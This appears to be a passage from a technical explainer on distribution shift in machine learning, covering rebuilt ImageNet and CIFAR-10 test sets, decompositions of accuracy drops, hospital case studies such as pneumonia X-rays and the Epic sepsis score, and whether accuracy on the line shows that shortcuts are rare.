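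A large gap in a small group could also come from a lack of examples, since 56 images are not many to learn from. One can check this by replacing the spurious feature with noise, as in the 2020 simulation, and retraining with the same group sizes. If the gap remains, a lack of examples is the more likely explanation.

The test set also needs enough examples from each group. A random sample of 1,000 images from the Waterbirds training population would include only about 12 waterbirds on land, so a measured accuracy of 60% on that group would have a standard error of 14 percentage points. The Waterbirds test set avoids this problem because each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

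Group accuracies can still miss the failure that Sanyal and colleagues describe, because nuisance features may not shift in any group of the training population. Detecting it requires data from a new environment. Fitted noise is a likely cause if a version of the model that stopped training before fitting the wrong labels does better on the new data, while the fully fitted version does at least as well on the ordinary test set.

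## When accuracy drops on new data, how much is due to each cause?

A model's accuracy on data from a new environment is usually lower than its old test score, and the drop can have several causes. The old score may have been too high because engineers tuned the model to that test set. The new population may differ from the old one, or one of the test sets may have been unusually easy or hard by chance. Researchers estimate how much each cause contributes in two main ways: comparing many models on the same pair of test sets, or comparing one model's errors on similar inputs from both populations.

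### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2019, engineers had been choosing image classifiers by their scores on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for almost a decade. To find out whether this had inflated the scores, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 images from the larger collection behind the original dataset, and two of the researchers labelled them. For ImageNet, they gathered photographs from Flickr and paid crowd workers to pick out the ones that showed the right object, which led to a final set of 10,000 images.

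Write T for the old test set and T′ for the new one, and P and P′ for the populations they come from. The rise in a model's error is then

$$R_{T'}-R_T=\underbrace{(R_P-R_T)}_{\text{adaptivity gap}}+\underbrace{(R_{P'}-R_P)}_{\text{distribution gap}}+\underbrace{(R_{T'}-R_{P'})}_{\text{sampling error}}.$$

The adaptivity gap is the harm from reusing the old test set. Overfitting to the training sample doesn't appear in the equation because it had already raised the error on the old test set.

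With 10,000 new images, the sampling error is very unlikely to exceed 2 points. The other two gaps are harder to separate because nobody can measure R_P directly, so a 10-point drop for a single model could come from either.

Comparing many models helps separate the two gaps because each should produce a different pattern. Later models followed more rounds of tuning on the same test images, so they should have larger adaptivity gaps. If adaptive overfitting were strong, a one-point gain on the old test set would bring less than a one-point gain on the new one, so a plot of new accuracy against old would have a slope below 1.

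Recht and colleagues found the opposite. Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models' ranking barely changed and the slopes were above 1:

$$\text{CIFAR-10: } a_{\text{new}}=1.69\,a_{\text{old}}-72.7, \qquad \text{ImageNet: } a_{\text{new}}=1.11\,a_{\text{old}}-20.2,$$

with accuracies in per cent. Here are four of the models.

| Dataset and model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop (points) |
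|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, best network | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

A slope above 1 might suggest that newer models are more robust, but there is a simpler explanation. Recht and colleagues describe a model in which each classifier has a skill s and each image has a difficulty, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The classifier's accuracy is

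$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, the number in the brackets falls by the same amount for every classifier. A fall of 0.45 takes an accuracy of 98.4% to 95.5% and an accuracy of 85.6% to 73.0%, almost exactly what happened to the two CIFAR-10 models in the table. So slightly harder images are enough to produce the steep slope, without any difference in robustness or any adaptive overfitting.

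Another experiment showed that the choice of images can easily make a test set harder. The researchers recorded the *selection frequency* of each ImageNet candidate, the share of crowd workers who picked it as an example of its class. They built three test sets from the same pool and removed incorrectly labelled images from all of them.

| How the images were chosen | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
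|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set's frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| At random from images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

The headline result comes from the set in the top row. Changing only the rule for choosing images changed accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the gap between the least and most accurate convolutional networks newer than AlexNet.

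Recht and colleagues acknowledge that the slope would not reveal the effect of reusing the test set if it had inflated every model's score by the same amount. The Kaggle results described earlier are better evidence on this because they mostly came from random splits of a single test set. To measure the adaptivity gap directly, a research group can make such a split at the start and withhold one part for several years.

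### A bias in choosing the new images

The images in the main ImageNet replication were much harder than the originals, even though the two sets were supposed to match in selection frequency. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced most of the difference to noise in those frequencies, which came from only about ten workers per image.

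They explain the problem with two piles of coins. The coins in one pile always land heads, and those in the other are fair. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that landed heads each time, the two piles have identical records. But on the next ten flips, the fair coins will land heads only about half the time.

Much the same happened with the images. ImageNet's creators had already filtered out confusing pictures, but the new candidates came from an unfiltered pool that probably contained many more of them. If an original image and a new candidate both scored 0.75, the candidate's score was more likely to be too high by chance. In Engstrom and colleagues' simplified model, with one illustrative choice of distributions, matching on n ratings per image produces a dataset in which a share n/(n + 4) follows the intended distribution and the rest follows the unfiltered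 pool. With ten ratings per image, 29% of the dataset is effectively unfiltered.

The researchers then collected 40 new ratings per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the replacements, up from 71% and 73% in the first measurement. Higher pay and stricter requirements for workers may explain the increases, but the workers could not tell which dataset an image came from. The original ratings also showed signs of the bias. When the researchers repeated the matching with five ratings per image instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points.

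Reweighting the new test set to match the original on the 40 ratings reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Even 40 ratings contain some noise. Correcting for it with a statistical model reduced the drop further to 3.6 points, with a margin of error of 1.5.

The 8.1 points that the correction explains are still part of the distribution gap, because the new images were harder to recognise. But the correction weakens the argument from the slope. It lowered the slope from 1.13 to 1.01 in Engstrom and colleagues' analysis, with a margin of error of 0.09, so the true slope could be slightly below 1. The remaining 3.6 points could come from adaptive overfitting, from other differences between the images, or from differences between workers that the analysis left out. Unless those other differences made the new images easier, adaptive overfitting accounts for at most about a third of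 the original drop.

### Splitting the distribution gap

The distribution gap can have different causes, which need different remedies. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) introduces a method called DISDE ("distribution shift decomposition") that separates changes in the mix of inputs from changes in the relation between input and correct answer. The two error rates it compares both come from data the model did not train on, so overfitting to the training sample does not distort the comparison.

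Let P be the source population, where the training data came from, and Q the target population. Write $r_P(x)$ and $r_Q(x)$ for the model's error rate on input x in each. To measure the effect of a changed relation, one would like to compare $r_P(x)$ with $r_Q(x)$ while keeping the mix of inputs fixed. Since this requires inputs that occur in both populations, Cai and colleagues define a *shared distribution* M, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both:

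$$m(x)\propto\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

The change in error then splits into

$$R_Q-R_P=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_M[r_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[r_P]}_{\text{harder familiar inputs}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_M[r_Q-r_P]}_{\text{changed relation}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[r_Q]-\mathbb{E}_M[r_Q]}_{\text{newer inputs}}.$$

The calculation changes one thing at a time. It first changes the mix of inputs from source to shared, then the relation between input and answer from source to target, and finally the mix of inputs from shared to target.

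Nobody can sample from M directly, but a second classifier can approximate it by reweighting the source and target rows. This classifier learns to predict from the inputs alone whether a row came from the source or the target. If it trains on equal numbers from each, every row's weight is the estimated probability that it came from the other population. A row that could only have come from its own population therefore gets a weight near zero. Weighted averages of the original model's errors then estimate the two terms that involve M.

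| Part of the drop | When it is large | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Harder familiar inputs | The target has more of the inputs that the model already found difficult in the source | Reweight the existing training data |
| Changed relation | The same inputs go with different answers in the target | Record more features, or label target data and retrain |
| Newer inputs | The model does badly on inputs that are rare or absent in the source | Collect and label examples of those inputs |

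Cai and colleagues tried this on US census data, training models to predict whether a person has a job. A model trained in West Virginia was right 70% of the time there but only 61% in Maryland. They had deliberately left education out of the features. People in Maryland tend to be more educated, and education affects employment, so people with the same features had different chances of having a job in the two states. With DISDE, they attributed much of the drop to a change in the relation between the features and employment. When they added education and retrained on West Virginia data, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

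They also created two shifts in age. When the training data contained nobody over 25, most of the drop came from newer inputs, and training on people of all ages raised accuracy in the general population from 66% to 73%. When young people were only overrepresented, the share due to harder familiar inputs was larger, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. Because they had created these shifts themselves, they could confirm that the method pointed to the right cause.

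DISDE can also use a model's internal features instead of the raw input. Cai and colleagues did this for networks that classify land use from satellite images, trained on images from before 2013 and tested on images from 2016 onwards. They compared an ordinary network with a *domain-adversarial* one, which is designed for such shifts and learns features that look as similar as possible in the source and target. The domain-adversarial network did no better on the later images. Making the features look alike reduced the accuracy lost to changes in the mix of features, but greatly increased the accuracy lost to changes in the relation between features and labels.

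### The colour rule's 75 points

The two-bit example is small enough to work through fully by hand. The colour rule's error rises from 15% in the pooled training population to 90% in deployment. By symmetry, the four possible inputs reduce to two cases, depending on whether shape and colour agree.

| | Bits agree | Bits disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training population | 67.5% | 32.5% |
| Share of deployment population | 30% | 70% |
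| Share of shared distribution | 48.3% | 51.7% |
| Colour rule's error in training population | 5.6% | 34.6% |
| Colour rule's error in deployment | 75% | 96.4% |

Moving from the training mix to the shared mix raises the error from 15% to 20.6%, because the bits disagree more often and the rule was always weaker on those inputs. Switching to the deployment relation raises it to 86.1%. Moving to the deployment mix, where disagreement is more common still, takes it to 90%. So harder familiar inputs account for 5.6 points, the changed relation for 65.5 and newer inputs for 3.9. ("Newer" is relative here, since every input also occurs in training.)

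This correctly suggests that reweighting the training data would not help. Giving more weight to the training rows where the bits disagree does not change how often colour is right in those rows, so the best rule would still follow colour.

The definition of the shared distribution is partly arbitrary, but it makes little difference here. Cai and colleagues mention an alternative, making m(x) proportional to the smaller of p(x) and q(x), which gives 5.7, 65.5 and 3.9 points.

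The choice of features matters more. With only the colour bit as input, both populations have the same mix of inputs, so the whole 75-point drop counts as a change in the relation between input and label.

The parts can also cancel out. The shape rule's error is 25% in both populations, but DISDE with both bits as input splits this zero change into 11.5 points from harder familiar inputs, 1.6 from the changed relation and −13.1 from newer inputs. So an unchanged score doesn't show that the population stayed the same, and a large value for one part of a drop doesn't by itself show that the model used a bad rule.

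### How common is concept shift?

Much research on distribution shift concentrates on covariate shift. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues tested whether this focus matches real data. They used five datasets of census and traffic records, with tasks such as predicting a person's income or the severity of a road accident. They used DISDE to divide up the drop in accuracy for 169 pairs of source and target, such as two American states, where accuracy had fallen by more than 8 points. In 87.2% of these pairs, more than half of the drop came from concept shift.

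They also studied seven shifts in detail.

| Task and shift | Drop (points) | Share due to changed relation | R² between source and target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi journey time, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
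| Accident severity, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The researchers created the last of these, an artificial shift within California, as an example dominated by covariate shift. The right-hand column shows how well a straight line predicts a model's accuracy in the target from its accuracy in the source, across 22 algorithms with many settings each. The fit is good only for the two shifts in which concept shift contributed little to the drop. Recht and colleagues' method infers the cause of a drop from the pattern across models, so it is less informative when concept shift is strong and there is no clear line to interpret.

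The 87.2% figure covers only pairs with large drops, in economic and traffic data, so it is not an estimate for machine learning in general. Liu and colleagues suspect that concept shift is common in tabular data because tables leave out relevant information; their income dataset, for example, had only nine features. They expect less of it in images and text, where the input usually contains most of what a person needs to give the right answer. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last revised August 2025) expands the study to eight datasets and 172 pairs, and again finds that concept shift is the most common kind. Methods designed to be robust to shift did no better than ordinary ones.

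The move from California to Puerto Rico supports the explanation about missing information. Liu and colleagues found that models fitted to the two places disagreed most about college-educated people in jobs such as management and education. Suspecting that language mattered in these jobs, they added a feature for English proficiency, and the drop in accuracy shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same feature did not significantly improve a model moved from California to South Dakota, so a missing variable that explains one shift may not explain another.

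### Which people and which features?

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a two-stage method for finding groups that lose much more accuracy than average. The analyst chooses a minimum group size and a minimum loss of accuracy. SHIFT first tests whether any group above that size has lost more than that amount, with separate tests for covariate and concept shift. If it finds such a group, it then tests whether a change involving only one or a few variables could account for the loss.

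The researchers applied SHIFT to a model that predicted unplanned hospital readmissions. Its accuracy fell by 6.1 points on average when they moved it from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves many poorer patients. In one group, which made up 41.8% of the new hospital's patients, it fell by 15.4 points. The variable most likely to explain both kinds of shift was the number of emergency department visits, which the two hospitals had extracted from their records differently. Once the researchers corrected this difference, covariate shift no longer caused a significant drop in accuracy in any group. Retraining on the new hospital's data might have hidden the error without fixing it.

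SHIFT can also guide retraining. When a model that predicted public health insurance coverage was moved from Nebraska to Louisiana, SHIFT pointed to demographic variables. Updating the model only for the affected group and those variables raised the AUC from 69.2% to 74.8%, compared with 73.0% for retraining on everything. The confidence intervals for the two updates overlap, so the targeted update's advantage is uncertain.

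At the group stage, a positive result means that the data contain evidence of harm, but a negative result may only mean that there were too few data. In a simulation with 8,000 rows from each population, the test for concept shift detected a harmed group in 56% of runs. At the variable stage, SHIFT flags any explanation that the data don't rule out, so a smaller dataset can produce a longer list of possible explanations.

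Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, take another approach with a method called SGShift. It keeps the old model h fixed and uses labelled target data to learn a small correction:

$$g\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[Y\mid X=x]\big)=h(x)+\delta^{\top}x.$$

Here g puts predictions on a convenient scale, such as log-odds for a yes-or-no question. A penalty pushes most of the weights in δ to zero, and the features with non-zero weights are those whose relation to the answer seems to have changed. One version adds, for each feature, an artificial copy that has no link to the answer. If the correction uses a real feature no more than its copy, the method discards that feature as a likely false alarm.

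On three healthcare datasets, corrections that used less than a third of the features recovered 90% of the lost performance. Reweighting for covariate shift recovered at most 15%, though Lyu and colleagues say this may be partly because the samples were too small for reweighting. In 87 further cases of income prediction across states, a correction using less than half of the features was always enough. For COVID-19 hospitalisation, the method showed that respiratory failure had become a weaker predictor after the Omicron variant arrived, which fits clinical evidence that Omicron affected the lungs less.

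A small correction can restore accuracy even when many things in the world have changed. If two features are closely related, correcting for one can make up for a change in the other. SGShift identifies changes in prediction, but finding their causes takes outside knowledge, as it did with the emergency department visits.

### Labels, overlap and unrecorded variables

All these methods need labelled data from the target, though possibly less than training a new model would. In simulations based on one of the healthcare datasets, SGShift found more than half of the changed features with 100 labelled target rows. The two-bit example shows why some labels are necessary. Unlabelled deployment data would show that the bits now disagree 70% of the time, but applying the error rates from training to this new mix predicts an error of 25.9%, when the true error is 90%. Without target labels, DISDE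 can estimate only the part of the drop due to harder familiar inputs, which is 5.6 of the 75 points.

The inputs must also overlap. In the census example where the training data contained nobody over 25, DISDE could not compare the relation between features and employment for older people. If that relation had changed too, DISDE would have attributed the resulting drop in accuracy to newer inputs. A large share for newer inputs is therefore a reason to collect data, but it doesn't show that the relation stayed the same. With raw images, a classifier may distinguish source from target almost perfectly, which leaves very few examples for estimating the shared distribution.

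The hardest problem is an unrecorded variable. Suppose that in each of two states, 80% of graduates and 50% of other people have jobs. If 20% of people are graduates in one state and 60% in the other, the employment rates are 56% and 68%. When the data includes education, we can see that only the mix of inputs has changed. If education is missing, people with identical recorded data have different chances of having a job in the two states, which looks like concept shift.

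*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) shows that when an unrecorded variable influences both the inputs and the answer, a change in how common its values are can produce covariate shift, label shift and concept shift at once. This can happen even if the relation among all the variables, including the unrecorded one, is the same everywhere. In one of the paper's simulations, the answer rose with the input within every environment, but a regression on the pooled data gave a negative slope. Adding summary statistics of each environment's inputs corrected the slope's direction, and adding a feature related to the unrecorded variable improved the predictions further.

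If a changed relation between features and labels accounts for much of the drop, the relation may really be different in the target population, the dataset may lack a variable, or someone may have measured a feature differently. An analyst cannot tell which from the target labels alone, but can test a suspected missing variable by adding it and repeating the decomposition, as Cai and colleagues did with education. If the changed relation still accounts for most of the drop, the cause may be a real change or another variable that nobody has thought of.

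## What does testing on held-out environments show, and what does it miss?

The methods in the previous section need labelled data from the place where accuracy fell, so they usually explain a failure after it has happened. To get a warning before deployment, engineers can set aside one of the environments they already have and treat it as new.

### Leaving one environment out

In *leave-one-environment-out* testing, an engineer with data from five hospitals trains a model on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each hospital has been the test set once. A random split puts patients from every hospital in both the training and test sets, so a pattern that holds only in these five hospitals helps the model as much on the test rows as on the training rows. The same pattern may fail at a held-out hospital. The corrected test on EEG recordings used the same procedure with people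 as the environments, keeping all of a person's segments on one side of the split.

It helps to test a model on both a random test set and a held-out hospital. If it does well on the random set and badly at the hospital, overfitting to individual rows is not the main problem.

The strength of the evidence depends mostly on the number of environments tested. Suppose a finished model passes at five new hospitals, chosen at random from those that will use it. With 95% confidence, it could still fail at up to 45% of all the hospitals that will use it, whether each test covered a thousand patients or a million. If engineers use the held-out scores to choose a model's settings, they need another held-out environment for the final test.

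### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. The researchers trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, then tested all three on patients whose images were not used in training. The table gives the models' AUCs.

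| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The two single-hospital networks did significantly worse at each other's hospitals. The network trained on both had the largest drop in AUC, from 0.931 to 0.815, mainly because the 0.931 was misleading. In nearly three quarters of the patient pairs that the AUC compares in the pooled test set, the patient with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the one without it is from NIH, so a model can rank them correctly just by recognising the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

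When tested on images from just one of the two hospitals, where recognising the hospital doesn't help, the joint network did about as well as the network trained on that hospital alone. In Indiana it scored higher than both single-hospital networks, but only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the difference could be chance. The held-out test therefore exposed an inflated score, but it doesn't show that pooling the data made the network worse.

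To test the cause directly, Zech and colleagues built five datasets of 20,000 patients each, drawn equally from the two large hospitals. In every dataset, 5% of patients had pneumonia. The datasets differed only in how those cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
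| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

With equal pneumonia rates, the network did about equally well in the familiar hospitals and in Indiana. A gap appeared only when knowing the hospital helped predict the disease. This result is much better evidence about the cause than the original comparison, in which the hospitals also differed in their patients and their labels. (Software labelled the Mount Sinai images, and it counted pneumonia as present even if the radiologist only mentioned it as a possibility.) The Indiana scores have margins of error of about 0.1, so it is less certain that the networks became worse at detecting pneumonia itself.

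The experiment doesn't show which visual cue the model used. A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of images from the two large hospitals. The metal tokens described earlier were a strong clue, but on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital. Cropping out the token would therefore probably not have prevented the network from identifying it.

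Zech and colleagues distinguish this failure from overfitting. They stopped training when accuracy on held-out patients stopped improving, and all their scores come from new patients.

### The Epic sepsis score

The software company Epic Systems sells hospitals a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that can quickly become fatal. In 2021 Karandeep Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the first version on almost 40,000 hospital stays in Michigan, as the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes. Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83, but the model's AUC in Michigan was 0.63. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients went on to have sepsis.

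The two evaluations used different labels, which may partly explain the model's apparent failure to carry over to a new hospital. Epic used billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis.

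Timing alone can make a large difference. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a later study in which the same model scored 77,000 patients at the same hospital.

| Predictions included | Sepsis patient ranked above a patient without sepsis |
|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 87% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% |
| Before anyone ordered a blood culture | 53% |

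A change of hospital cannot explain these differences. The researchers suspect that the model inferred clinicians' suspicions from the tests and treatments they ordered, which would be a form of leakage. The figures fit that explanation but don't prove it, because early prediction is also harder for a model that uses only the patient's symptoms.

Measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version of the model on 198,494 hospital visits. With the same patients and scores, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions they used.

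A fair comparison of hospitals therefore has to keep the definition fixed. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, did this for both versions at four US health systems. The first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so performance does depend on the hospital. The second version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 after each site had adjusted the model to its own past data. That range was 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

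Both versions of the model are therefore better than the 0.63 suggested, at least in some places. But the alert threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases with the second version ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or raise far too many alerts. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before admission, which is more common at some sites. If so, differences in the mix of patients could explain the variation between sites, even if the model hasn't learned a shortcut.

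### How a shortcut can pass

In the two-bit example, holding out an environment does not reveal that a model relies on the colour rule. An engineer could train on the environment where colour predicts the wrong label 10% of the time and test on the one where it does so 20% of the time, without detecting the problem.

| Held-out environment | Colour rule's error | Shape rule's error |
|---|---|---|
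| Colour errs 20% of the time | 20% | 25% |
| Colour errs 10% of the time | 10% | 25% |
| Deployment (not available for testing) | 90% | 25% |

The colour rule has a lower error than the shape rule whichever training environment the engineer holds out. The shape rule would do better only if the colour rule erred more than 25% of the time in the held-out environment. The colour rule's error doubles from 10% to 20% in the first test, which is a warning sign. But error can also rise because the new inputs are harder, as with the rebuilt ImageNet test set.

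Whether a held-out test reveals a shortcut depends on what differs between the environments. Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained six networks to tell men from women in CelebA photographs and treated hair colour as the irrelevant feature. When the test photographs showed hair colours absent from training, average accuracy fell from 97.9% to 87.8%. When the test photographs showed the same hair colours as in training but reversed their link with gender, average accuracy fell from 99.1% to 28.3%. An engineer who ran only the first test would have badly underestimated how much the networks depended on hair colour.

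Some shortcuts hold in every environment that could be held out. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a chest tube. A network can learn to recognise the tube instead of the collapsed lung. Because hospitals everywhere use chest tubes, the network may do well at each new hospital and still miss untreated patients, for whom a diagnosis is most useful. To detect this failure, the test would have to separate patients by stage of treatment.

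A single hospital can also contain more than one environment. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell the two departments' images apart perfectly. Pneumonia was present in 41.1% of the ward images and 32.8% of the emergency ones, so even a network trained and used only at Mount Sinai could learn to predict pneumonia partly from the scanner.

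### Accuracy on the line

If spurious features often caused serious failures, we might expect the models that do best on ordinary test data to do worse than others in new environments. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared accuracy in the two settings across more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour rules to modern neural networks. They tested each model on data from its training distribution and from a shifted one, transformed both accuracies with the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ, and fitted a straight line to the results.

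| Training data | Shifted test data | R² of the line | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A rebuilt test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | A rebuilt test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

In all these cases, models that were more accurate in distribution were generally also more accurate out of distribution, a pattern now called *accuracy on the line*. In the experiments on CIFAR-10, more training data, longer training and different regularisation moved models along the line relating the two accuracies but did not change the line. So the usual remedies for overfitting improved both accuracies but did not make a model better on the shifted data than expected from its in-distribution accuracy.

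The linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data had exceptions. On Camelyon17, where models look for tumours in tissue slides, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals had anywhere from about 50% to 95% at a new one. The relationship also failed to hold for some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10.

Other researchers have often taken accuracy on the line as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. But Miller and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether improving in-distribution accuracy was the best way to improve accuracy on other distributions.

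The two-bit example shows why the inference fails. Consider a family of models that follow the colour bit with probability w and the shape bit otherwise, so that they differ only in how much they rely on the spurious feature. In an environment where colour errs with probability e, such a model's accuracy is

$$0.75+w\,(0.25-e).$$

In the environment where colour errs 10% of the time, accuracy rises from 75% to 90% as w goes from 0 to 1. Where colour errs 20% of the time, it rises from 75% to 80%. The models lie exactly on a rising line, but the more accurate ones rely more on the shortcut. In deployment, accuracy falls from 75% to 10% over the same range of w. The line changes direction at e = 0.25, where colour becomes less reliable than shape.

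A rising line is also weak evidence of whether all the models share a shortcut. If every model loses 12 points in a new environment because of the same spurious feature, the whole line moves down but the models' ranking stays the same.

### Does the pattern depend on which models are compared?

Another reply is that earlier studies compared the wrong models. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues took ten networks pretrained on Camelyon17 with different seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, for between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly all ten networks, the versions that were more accurate on data from the training hospitals tended to be less accurate on data from the new one.

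This trend disappeared when the researchers pooled the ten networks and kept only the versions trained for ten passes. Those versions had nearly equal in-distribution accuracy, but their accuracy at the new hospital varied widely, much as in earlier studies. The researchers also found inverse relationships between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds and a collection of paper abstracts from different years. Sanyal and colleagues found a similar reversal when networks fitted noisy labels.

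The inverse trend on Camelyon17 covers a narrow range of in-distribution accuracy and is hard to see among models trained in the ordinary way. It became obvious when Teney and colleagues added models trained with a method that forces them to use different features. Few engineers would train models this way, so the result shows that more robust models exist, but not that ordinary training would produce them. The result still undermines the common practice of choosing a model by in-distribution accuracy, which in these cases would have missed the best model for the new environment.

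### Misspecified benchmarks

A held-out environment also may not reveal that a model relies on spurious features. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal this reliance in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* A related paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes such a condition: the spurious correlation must reverse in the test environment or become weak enough compared with the noise. The held-out environment in the two-bit example fails this condition because colour is still more reliable than shape there.

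Salaudeen and colleagues call a benchmark *misspecified* if a model that uses every correlation in the training data still does well on the shifted test data. They prove that accuracy on the line disappears when a benchmark meets their conditions for being well specified, so a benchmark with a clear rising line cannot be a good test of robustness to shortcuts. Most of the datasets they examined from DomainBed and WILDS, two widely used collections of data from distinct environments, showed accuracy on the line.

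Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) recommends prioritising benchmarks without "accuracy on the line", the pattern in which models that do better on familiar data also do better on data from new environments. It also recommends not relying on averages across datasets, which can hide large differences. For new benchmarks, it suggests looking for natural events that change the data, such as a pandemic.

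If they are right, accuracy on the line in these benchmarks is no evidence that shortcuts are rare. But the audit doesn't show that shortcuts are common either. A benchmark that is misspecified in their sense could still represent a particular deployment fairly, if its correlations persist in that deployment. Using only benchmarks without a rising line would make failures look more typical than they are. Such benchmarks can show whether a model relies on a shortcut, but estimating how often that will matter requires environments chosen to resemble the deployment.

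### Groups hidden in the average

Even if accuracy rises along a line for a whole test set, it may fall for part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, present a method called OODSelect for finding such parts. They train hundreds or thousands of models on the same data and record which out-of-distribution examples each model gets right. For a chosen size S, the method looks for the S examples that minimise

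$$\mathrm{corr}\big(\text{in-distribution accuracy},\ \text{accuracy on the chosen examples}\big)$$

across the models. There are far too many possible subsets to try them all, so OODSelect gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually, with a penalty that keeps their sum close to S.

The table gives the largest subset of each test set for which they found a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

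| Dataset | Out-of-distribution examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects in photographs from a new source | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife photographs, new camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
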